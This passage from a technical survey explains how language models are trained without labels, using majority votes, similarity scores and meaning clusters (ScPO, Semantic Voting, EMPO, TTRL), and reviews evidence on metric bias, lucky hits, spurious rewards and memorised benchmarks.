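Work from 2026 has moved from DPO pairs to reinforcement learning, but it still bears on whether agreement between programs is a sound basis for training. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for matching the most common outputs on LiveCodeBench. Average accuracy rose from 30.8 to 36.9 percent, but the share of problems with at least one correct program in 64 attempts fell from 48.9 to 45.0 percent. The statistical uncertainty is about as large as these changes, though the share fell in all four training runs. Launer and colleagues attribute the drop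 to substantial agreement among incorrect programs, which repeatedly earned rewards for the same errors.

Keeping the tests fixed while the programs improve causes another problem. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model to write both programs and tests, and rewards those that agree with each other. To discourage tests that any program would pass, it also rewards tests that fail deliberately damaged copies of a program. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed rule for deciding which programs to trust becomes less accurate during training, because the reliability of both programs and tests keeps changing. ScPO's rising vote threshold responds to a similar shift. With a fixed rule and no labels, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder improved by 14.5 percent relative to its starting score. Readjusting the rule during training with as few as ten labelled problems increased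 the improvement to 21.6 percent, close to that from training with real tests.

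## Measuring agreement in open-ended text

Votes add up only when several responses give the same answer. This rarely happens in open-ended text, because two good translations, summaries or pieces of advice almost never match word for word. If eight responses all have different wording, each gets one vote, the vote margin is zero, and ScPO has nothing to train on. Researchers have therefore replaced exact matching with similarity measures, which give partial credit to responses that are close but not identical.

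### Average similarity as a vote

A common method scores each response by its average similarity to the other responses to the same prompt. With $N$ responses, the score of response $y_i$ is

$$s(y_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}u(y_i,y_j),$$

where $u(y_i,y_j)$ measures how good $y_i$ would be if $y_j$ were the correct answer. The measure can be anything from word overlap to a grade from another language model. As in ScPO, the top and bottom responses form the preference pair. Some versions also compare each response with itself, which leaves the ranking unchanged if every self-comparison gets the same value.

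The score comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate output with the lowest expected error instead of the most probable one (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, *It's MBR All the Way Down*, 2023). The correct answer is unknown, so the method calculates expected error by treating the model's own samples as plausible correct answers. The score therefore tracks quality only to the extent that those samples resemble good answers.

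Majority voting is a special case. If $u$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, a response's average $u$ over all $N$ responses, including itself, is its answer's vote share. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves that under this measure, the most frequent answer has the lowest expected error, equal to one minus its vote share. An answer with five of eight votes has an expected error of 3/8, whether or not it is correct.

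### Four translations and one pair

*Semantic Voting* uses the German line "Facepalm und im Boden versinken" as an example. A model's translations of it include A, B and C below. Suppose D is a fourth response and a program has measured the similarities in the table, which are invented for illustration.

| Translation | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Facepalm and sink into the ground | – | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
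| B: Facepalm and sink to the ground | 0.95 | – | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| C: Flop and sink into the ground | 0.80 | 0.75 | – | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| D: Facepalm and die of embarrassment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 |

A has the highest average, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.45)/3 = 0.73, and D has the lowest because its wording is unusual. DPO would therefore train the model to prefer A to D, whereas an exact vote would have produced a four-way tie. However, the German idiom describes embarrassment so strong that one wants to vanish, and only D makes this clear.

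### Training on similarity pairs

#### Translation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained two 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual models, BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Each model sampled 8 to 32 translations of each source sentence. BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of text, then compared the translations with one another. The training sentences came without correct translations, although each prompt included two worked examples.

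On an English-to-Chinese test from 2022, DPO raised BLOOMZ-mt's BLEURT score from 59.0 to 67.6. Its score on COMET, a learned metric not used to build the pairs, rose from 79.1 to 83.7. Sampling 32 translations from the model before DPO and keeping the most central one scored 66.8 on BLEURT and 82.1 on COMET, slightly worse than the DPO-trained model did in a single pass. Gains on a Chinese-to-English test from 2021 were smaller, at 3.6 BLEURT points and 1.7 COMET points.

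#### Instruction following

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) extended the method to general requests in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 3,000 example conversations, then trained them with three rounds of DPO, each using 3,000 new prompts and twelve responses per prompt.

Wu and colleagues measured similarity with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade responses. It graded each response from 1 to 5, using each of the others in turn as the reference answer, which takes more than a hundred comparisons per prompt. To find out whether the comparisons were worth the computation, they also had Prometheus grade each response without a reference, then paired the highest-graded response with the lowest. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, and scores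 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another test of instruction following.

| Training | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Grades without references | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Average grades against other responses | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

Comparing responses with one another gave better results on both tests and at both sizes. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade better with a reference, and that averaging many grades reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses from the 13B model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's response in 46.7 percent of cases and the original's in 10 percent, and had no preference in the rest.

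These experiments used outside supervision, because Prometheus had already been trained to grade, but a specialised judge may not be essential. Wu and colleagues raised Llama-3 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 7.52 using the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model as the judge, compared with 7.55 with Prometheus.

#### Translation and summaries with a small embedding model

*Semantic Voting* measures agreement with SimCSE, a small embedding model that converts each response into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Building pairs this way took 0.1 to 5 percent of the time needed when the language model evaluated its own responses.

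The model samples 64 responses per prompt, and a clustering program keeps only the largest group of similar ones. The responses with the highest and lowest average similarity within that group form the pair. In the German example, clustering might discard translation D before the scoring. The model would then get no direct training against D, but it also could not choose D as the preferred response.

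In the experiments, six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters translated German, French, Russian and Spanish into English, and summarised news articles and medical abstracts. They trained on the test inputs without seeing the reference answers. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, rose by 0.7 to 3.8 points for Qwen 7B but only by 0.4 to 0.6 for Llama 8B. On news summaries, a similar overlap score rose by 4.3 points for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama.

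Some of the larger gains may come from a drop in unusable responses. A few untrained models scored zero on a summary task because they produced no valid answers, and Qwen 7B's responses were sometimes cut off during long reasoning, before they reached an answer. Most of the improvement carried over to other translation tests, where average BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 for Qwen 1.5B and from 7.3 to 8.2 for Llama 1B, although Llama got worse at translating French.

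Semantic voting was also more stable than two alternatives in which the model evaluated itself. Pairs based on the model's own confidence reduced Llama 8B's German BLEU score from 20.2 to zero, and pairs based on its own grades reduced its French score from 24.3 to 11.5. Semantic voting's worst result was a drop of 0.1 points on one summary measure. For Llama 3B, however, confidence-based pairs gave larger gains than semantic voting on all four translation tasks.

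### Typical and popular answers

Average similarity favours a typical response, one near the middle of the samples, while a vote favours the most popular answer. The difference is easiest to see with embeddings. If each response has a vector $v_i$ of length one, its average cosine similarity to all $N$ responses, including itself, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_i\cdot v_j=v_i\cdot\bar v,\qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j.$$

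The winner is therefore the response whose vector is closest in direction to the average vector $\bar v$. When the responses form two clusters, that average can lie between them, where there may be few or no responses.

Suppose that someone asks how to take a certain medicine. Three responses recommend taking it with food, two recommend an empty stomach, and one only suggests following the instructions on the packet. Let responses with the same advice have a similarity of 1, opposite advice 0.2, and the vague response 0.7 with each of the others. The average similarities are then:

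- with food: (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.7)/5 = 0.62
- on an empty stomach: (1 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.7)/5 = 0.46
- follow the packet: (5 × 0.7)/5 = 0.70

Half the responses say "with food", but a vague response has the highest average similarity to the others. The vague response would therefore be marked as chosen, and one recommending an empty stomach would be rejected. If the medicine needs an empty stomach, training would replace a correct instruction with a vague one. A vote would have chosen "with food", which is worse for the patient than the vague response if the medicine needs an empty stomach, but better if it needs food.

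Clustering before scoring reduces this problem, because responses that disagree may end up in different groups. Semantic Voting selects a popular group and then a typical response within it. Its results dropped considerably when the researchers skipped the similarity scores and used group size alone, pairing a response from the largest group with one from the smallest.

### Meaning clusters as a reward

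Clustering can also restore something close to an ordinary vote. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which groups rollouts by the meaning of their final answers. Each rollout's reward is the fraction of all rollouts that fall in its group, and GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages. If eight rollouts form groups of five, two and one, the rollouts in those groups get rewards of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and advantages of about 0.76, −1.07 and −1.68.

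The method aims to lower the semantic entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of rollouts in group $c$. Entropy is zero when all rollouts have the same meaning and highest when they are spread evenly over many meanings. In the example it is 0.90. The average reward is $\sum_c p_c^2$, or 0.47, which likewise reaches its maximum of 1 when every rollout falls in one group. A wrong group can win as easily as a right one, so Zhang and colleagues drop prompts with very high or very low entropy. They regard very scattered answers as unreliable, and further training on near-unanimous ones as redundant and likely to cause overconfidence.

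The EMPO researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics and economics. They used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to check whether two final answers meant the same thing. The table compares EMPO with GRPO trained on reference answers, and with the base model given five worked examples in the prompt. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test like GPQA but covers more subjects.

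| Accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro, 7B | GPQA, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 14B | GPQA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 32.1 | 15.9 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| Untrained, five examples | 46.8 | 23.5 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| EMPO | 50.1 | 28.8 | 58.8 | 35.3 |
| GRPO with reference answers | 54.5 | 33.8 | 59.6 | 35.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, EMPO raised the 7B model's accuracy by 18 points, but giving the model five examples raised it by almost 15 without any training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to present an answer. EMPO compares only the final answers, which are usually short, and not the reasoning. It extends voting to answers that are worded differently, but these results don't cover essays or long advice.

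*Semantic Voting* tested EMPO on translation, alongside a version of GRPO with average similarity as the reward. Average performance was competitive, but the similarity reward gave less consistent results from run to run. The paper attributes this to the reward's fine gradations, many of which rank responses in the wrong order. GRPO's formula probably makes this worse, since dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences in similarity into large advantages. Sorting the similarity scores into five levels made training steadier.

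### Agreement about individual facts

A long biography can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about their career, and a single similarity score for the whole text can't show which claims are right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) score each claim separately in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from a response and turns each one into a question. Llama-1 7B then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response for DPO.

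This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answers match the claim. In one example from the paper, a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist, and the matching question is what instrument Ma plays. If 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim scores 0.95, the share of the largest group. A response therefore gains from raising topics that the model knows well, even if it makes a mistake about them. Counting only the answers that match the claim would give the flute claim 0.05 or less.

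Tian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 59 well-known people and on questions about 50 medical conditions, none of which appeared in training. They used Wikipedia to count the correct and incorrect facts in each response. They compared the results with those of the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on sampled responses. The table also includes a version of the method that built its preference pairs using Wikipedia.

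| Facts per response (correct / incorrect) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pairs from repeated answers | Pairs checked against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Llama-1 7B | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Biographies, Llama-2 7B | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
| Medical answers, Llama-1 7B | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Medical answers, Llama-2 7B | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

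Training Llama-1 on preference pairs from repeated answers reduced errors in its biographies by 76 percent, but it also reduced correct facts by 23 percent, so the biographies contained about half as many claims in total. Pairs checked against Wikipedia reduced errors while increasing the number of correct facts. On medical questions, pairs from repeated answers hardly changed Llama-1's accuracy, and the number of errors rose slightly.

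### Whether the central response is the best

Central responses are better than peripheral ones on average. To check this, Semantic Voting reversed its preference pairs and trained models to prefer the least typical response. The reversed pairs always gave worse results than the normal ones, and almost always left the model worse than before training. This suggests that training on the model's own responses isn't enough to explain the gains from the normal pairs, since the reversed pairs used the model's own responses too.

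But centrality only weakly predicts the exact order of quality. *Semantic Voting* compares its ranking of translations with one from MetricX, a network trained to predict human quality ratings. Kendall's tau for the two rankings was between 0.10 and 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs. The more central of two randomly chosen translations was therefore also the one with the better MetricX rating only 55 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

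For instruction following, Wu and colleagues found even weaker agreement. They ranked 30 responses from Llama-3 8B to each MT-Bench question by average grade, using six judges. The rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores was between 0.05 and 0.14. It may be low partly because responses from one model are often about equally good.

Training can still work with such a weak signal because a preference pair uses only the two ends of the ranking. A response far from all the others is often flawed in some way, while the order of two responses near the middle is mostly noise. Translation results are consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues paired each translation with its neighbour in a ranking of 32, the trained model scored 60.4 on BLEURT for Chinese-to-English, compared with 63.9 when they paired the best with the worst.

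A model that measures quality well can select good responses without comparing them. Wu and colleagues used several methods to pick one of 30 responses from each of five Llama models, without any training. Prometheus raised the average MT-Bench score by 0.13 when it graded each response separately and by 0.28 when it compared responses with one another. Starling, a reward model of the same size that scores responses without references, raised it by 0.34. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus response may not be the best.

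### Length, detail and variety

The effect on length depends on the measure. With Prometheus as the judge, Wu and colleagues found that responses grew longer in every round of DPO, while pairs from grades without references lengthened them only slightly. A detailed response may do better in these comparisons because it covers more of what the others contain. Length does not explain the whole improvement, since AlpacaEval's win rates adjust for it and picking the longest of 30 responses lowered the win rate by 3.5 points on average.

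Tian and colleagues' method can have the opposite effect, because adding an uncertain fact lowers a response's average. Suppose a biography has four claims that each score 0.9. A fifth claim is correct but obscure, and only 5 of the model's 20 answers to the matching question fall in the largest group, so it scores 0.25. Including it lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.77, so the biography ranks higher without it. This may be one reason why the Llama models lost correct facts. But for Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained on human preferences, the same method raised the number of correct facts per biography from 19.0 to 20.9 and reduced errors from 6.4 to 4.8.

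Tian and colleagues did not count well-known and obscure facts separately, so it is unknown whether the lost facts were mostly obscure. The translation and instruction-following experiments did not count specific details. The loss of rare correct details is therefore a plausible risk that none of these experiments measured. A direct test would be to identify correct details that appear in only one or two of the sampled responses, then measure how often the model produces them before and after training.

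The evidence on variety is better. *Semantic Voting* reports that one round of training narrowed the spread of Qwen 7B's response embeddings by 13 to 21 percent on translation and by 11 and 16 percent on the two summary tasks. The share of distinct words fell by less than 1 percent on translation and by less than 2 percent on summaries. The responses therefore became more alike mostly in meaning, and counting distinct words would have missed most of the change.

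*Semantic Voting* argues that this is not a serious practical problem, because developers rarely repeat such training many times and users who want variety can raise the sampling temperature. But Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, as did some of the experiments with voted answers in mathematics. A higher temperature also makes every unlikely response more common, including the bad ones, so it may not bring back the particular good responses that training suppressed.

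### Bias towards the similarity measure

A model trained on similarity scores can learn to raise those scores without getting better at the task. Yang and colleagues showed this with BLOOMZ-mt on Chinese-to-English translation. They varied $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. They ranked the training translations with BLEURT and used BLEU and COMET only for testing.

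| $\beta$ | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

Setting $\beta$ to 0.3 gives the best BLEURT score, but it lowers the BLEU and COMET scores well below where they were before training. Yang and colleagues noticed that small values of $\beta$ led to repetitive translations, which BLEU and COMET penalised heavily. They used 0.7 for their main results, where all three scores are at least as high as before training. BLEU and COMET need reference translations, so detecting the problem required correct answers even though building the pairs did not. No human readers assessed the translations.

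The bias also depends on the measure and the task. When Wu and colleagues picked the most central of 30 responses without any training, Prometheus raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 points on average and word overlap raised it by 1.3. SFR-Embedder, a large embedding model, lowered it by 1.4 points and tended to select longer responses. They suspect that embedding models, which learn to tell texts apart at a high level, miss small differences between similar responses. Training with DPO on preference pairs based on word overlap brought no substantial gain, and performance fell in the third round.

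Embeddings worked better for the short translations in *Semantic Voting*, but weaker models were sensitive to the choice of embedding model. With Qwen 1.5B, four embedding models led to average BLEU scores between 17.8 and 18.5, all well above the untrained model's 15.1. With Llama 1B, SimCSE raised the average from 3.6 to 5.1, while DeBERTa-v3 resulted in 3.5. *Semantic Voting* suggests that Llama 1B's responses are more scattered, so different embedding models more often place different responses in the middle.

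## The majority answer as a reward in GRPO

When problems have short final answers, a program can count matching answers without a similarity measure. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning) uses that count to set the rewards in GRPO. It is called "test-time" because Zuo and colleagues train a model on a benchmark's problems, without their answers, and then measure its accuracy on the same problems.

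### One step of TTRL

1. The current policy samples 64 rollouts for a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. To save computation, the program keeps only 32 of the rollouts for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO normalises the rewards within the group to get each rollout's advantage.
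5. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.
6. When the problem comes up again, the updated policy samples new rollouts and the program takes a fresh vote.

Small benchmarks need many passes, so Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 30 over the 83 problems of AMC (another mathematics competition), and 10 over MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The pseudo-label for a problem can therefore change many times during training.

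### Results on mathematics and science questions

The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after training, averaged over 16 responses per problem. Each model trained on each benchmark separately.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
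| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All six models improved on all three mathematics benchmarks. Gains on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. TTRL also improved DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, from 51.7 to 69.2 percent on AIME 2024. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences on that benchmark mean little.

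On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from majority votes as from the true answers to the same problems. Training on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so the model did more than adapt to particular test questions. The reward rule does not depend on GRPO, since two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results with the 1.5B model. But training was sensitive to its settings, and some early runs on AIME failed because of an unsuitable temperature or batch size.

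Zuo and colleagues emphasise that a trained model can become more accurate than its original majority vote. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority vote among 16 responses. They attribute this to the fresh votes, which become more accurate as the model improves. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) did not find the same gain in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, where they trained the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TTRL on the same 83 AMC problems. Accuracy rose from 66.0 to 70.3 percent, well short of the 83.1 percent the untrained model reached by voting among 32 responses.

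### How the vote share sets the size of each push

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages depend only on the share $f$ of rollouts in the training group that match the pseudo-label. The average reward is $f$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because a fraction $f$ of the rewards lies $1-f$ above the average and the rest lie $f$ below it. The advantages of agreeing and disagreeing rollouts are therefore

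$$A_{\text{agree}}=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=\frac{0-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

| Rollouts matching the pseudo-label | Each agreeing rollout | Each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.53 | −0.65 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| 31 of 32 | 0.18 | −5.57 |

GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so a rollout that matches the majority answer gets a larger push when the majority is weak. A reward of 1 stands out more when the average is 0.3 than when it is 0.625. This makes sense when the rewards come from checked answers, because the model can learn a lot from a rare correct solution to a hard problem. But when they come from votes, a low share usually means that the pseudo-label is less reliable, and each rollout that matches it still gets a larger push. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify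 noise in this situation, and proposes rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong.

The total push towards the majority answer changes much less. Averaged over the whole group, it is $f\,A_{\text{agree}}=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, or 0.46 when 3 of 10 rollouts agree and 0.48 when 5 of 8 do. It is greatest when half the rollouts agree. ScPO's margin weights would differ more between these two votes. A 5-to-3 split between two answers gets a weight of 0.25, while an answer with 3 of 10 votes can get at most 0.2. ScPO's usual threshold would drop the problem with the 3-of-10 vote.

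A unanimous group gives no training signal, because every reward equals the group average and so every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues show that as the majority's share $f$ approaches 1, the penalty on disagreeing rollouts grows without limit, while the advantage of agreeing rollouts shrinks to zero. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the largest possible penalty is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which occurs when a single rollout disagrees. That rollout gets this penalty even if it has the only correct answer.

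### Lucky hits

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority vote gave the correct pseudo-label for only 37 percent of problems, but 92 percent of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong.

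When the pseudo-label is wrong, only rollouts that match it and rollouts with the correct answer get the wrong reward. If their shares are $f$ and $p$, the share of correct rewards is $1-f-p$. Suppose that 5 of 32 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 2 give the correct one, and the other 25 are scattered over many wrong answers. Then 25 of the 32 rewards (78 percent) are correct. The argument depends on the wrong answers being scattered. In the earlier example with five answers of 12, two of 15 and one of 9, only one of the eight rewards is correct if the true answer is 15.

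Scattered answers were common on AIME, where the untrained model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6 percent of its responses. But the 92 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model answered correctly about 13 percent of the time, so a program that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have assigned the correct reward about 87 percent of the time without teaching the model anything.

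The incorrect rewards also have the most influence on the update. In the example with 32 rollouts, each of the five that match the wrong pseudo-label has an advantage of 2.32, while every other rollout, including the two correct ones, has −0.43. Because of lucky hits, the update correctly discourages most wrong answers, but the only answer it encourages is also wrong.

A better test than the accuracy of individual rewards is to compare the whole update with the one that true answers would have produced. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* made this comparison after 20 steps of training on votes. Although the majority was correct on only 35 percent of prompts, the voted labels produced 98 percent of the update's component in the direction set by the true answers, along with some movement in other directions. This supports Zuo and colleagues' broader claim that training can work with many wrong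 labels.

### Rewards compared with DPO pairs

ScPO and TTRL use the same votes differently. In the example with answers of 12, 15 and 9, ScPO trains only on a pair that prefers 12 to 9. TTRL raises the probability of all five solutions ending in 12 and penalises the other three equally, whether they end in 15 or 9. If 12 is correct, TTRL also trains the model against 15, its most common mistake. If 15 is correct, TTRL directly lowers the probability of both correct solutions, while ScPO affects them only indirectly.

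ScPO and TTRL both lose information. ScPO discards six of the eight rollouts, though it keeps the vote margin as a weight. TTRL uses every rollout in the training group but records only whether each one matches the majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this ignores the quality of every solution outside the majority. EMPO rewards each rollout by the size of its answer group, so it still distinguishes the second most common answer from the least common.

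On a small set of problems, ScPO's filtering can leave too little to train on. From the 83 AMC problems, Gkountouras and colleagues got only 12 pairs for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and its accuracy rose only from 66.0 to 66.4 percent. TTRL raised accuracy to 70.3 percent but took 8.1 hours of GPU time, compared with 1.0 for ScPO.

ScPO votes once per round, while TTRL takes a new vote each time a problem comes up. Fresh votes seem to help even when they are hardly more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* relabelled the responses from step 20 with the model's majority answers from before training. These older labels were correct on 33 percent of prompts, against 35 percent for the current ones, but they delivered only 63 percent of the useful component of the update, while the current labels delivered 98 percent.

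DPO can use fresh votes too. Wang and colleagues' PC-Dr.DPO, which pairs majority responses with the rest, samples 32 new rollouts per prompt and builds eight pairs for each update. They compared it with TTRL, which also sampled 32 rollouts and trained on eight of them. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ordinary vote counting, PC-Dr.DPO reached 44.6 percent on AMC and 71.4 percent on MATH-500, while TTRL reached 44.8 and 70.9 percent. PC-Dr.DPO also reweighted its pairs and sometimes reused old solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between DPO and GRPO. Still, the similar scores suggest that fresh votes and enough usable problems matter more than the choice between pairs and rewards.

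The gap between the two methods was larger on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. TTRL lowered the same Qwen model's score from 53.6 to 46.0 percent, while the full version of PC-Dr.DPO, which also changes how it picks the winning answer, raised the score to 64.7 percent.

### Whether the votes cause the gains

A model's accuracy can rise during this kind of training for reasons that have little to do with the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under different reward rules, using mathematics problems separate from the MATH-500 benchmark. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500.

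| Rollouts that got a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that presented an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For the third row, Shao and colleagues trained the model only on problems where the majority answer was wrong, so it was rewarded for matching wrong answers. It still gained 24.1 points. Majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, so a large gain for this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that the votes were informative.

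#### How random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the net effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO's objective that limits how far a token's probability moves on one batch of rollouts. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, pushes further in that direction no longer count, but pushes back do. Without clipping, one would expect random rewards to cancel out, because they push a response up as often as down.

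*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $\epsilon$ set to 0.2. A token with probability 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. It can only pass the lower limit, where the updates that clipping leaves in place raise its probability. A token with probability 0.5 can pass either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so clipping doesn't favor it in the same way. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does with high probability. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

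One habit this strengthens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its solutions, even though it cannot run the code. The model wrote code in 65 percent of its responses to MATH-500, and those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90 percent. Making the model begin its response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

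Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses that contained Python, rewarding the required format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong majority answers still did. They suggest that a wrong pseudo-label may be close enough to the truth that the rewarded responses contain mostly sound reasoning, and that the model must produce a readable answer to match any label.

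Zuo and colleagues' own results suggest that some of the gain in accuracy comes from how the model presents its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems but 36.3 percent of those at the middle level, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2 percent. The model had probably been failing many easy problems because it rambled or never gave a clear final answer, which any reward that favours short, complete responses could fix.

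#### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen models had been trained on many of the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, the Qwen figures dropped to 0 and 2 percent.

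The same test points to memorisation on the other mathematics benchmarks in TTRL's main results. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 42 percent of AMC problems and 20 percent of AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025. If the model has memorised the answers, training may only need to make it retrieve them more reliably.

To rule this out, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and trained on versions with five and ten steps. Rewarding the true answer steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before training. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers brought at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Wu and colleagues did not test ordinary majority votes, which are right on some problems and wrong on others, so it is still unclear how well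 TTRL would do on unfamiliar arithmetic.

#### Evidence from other models and newer problems

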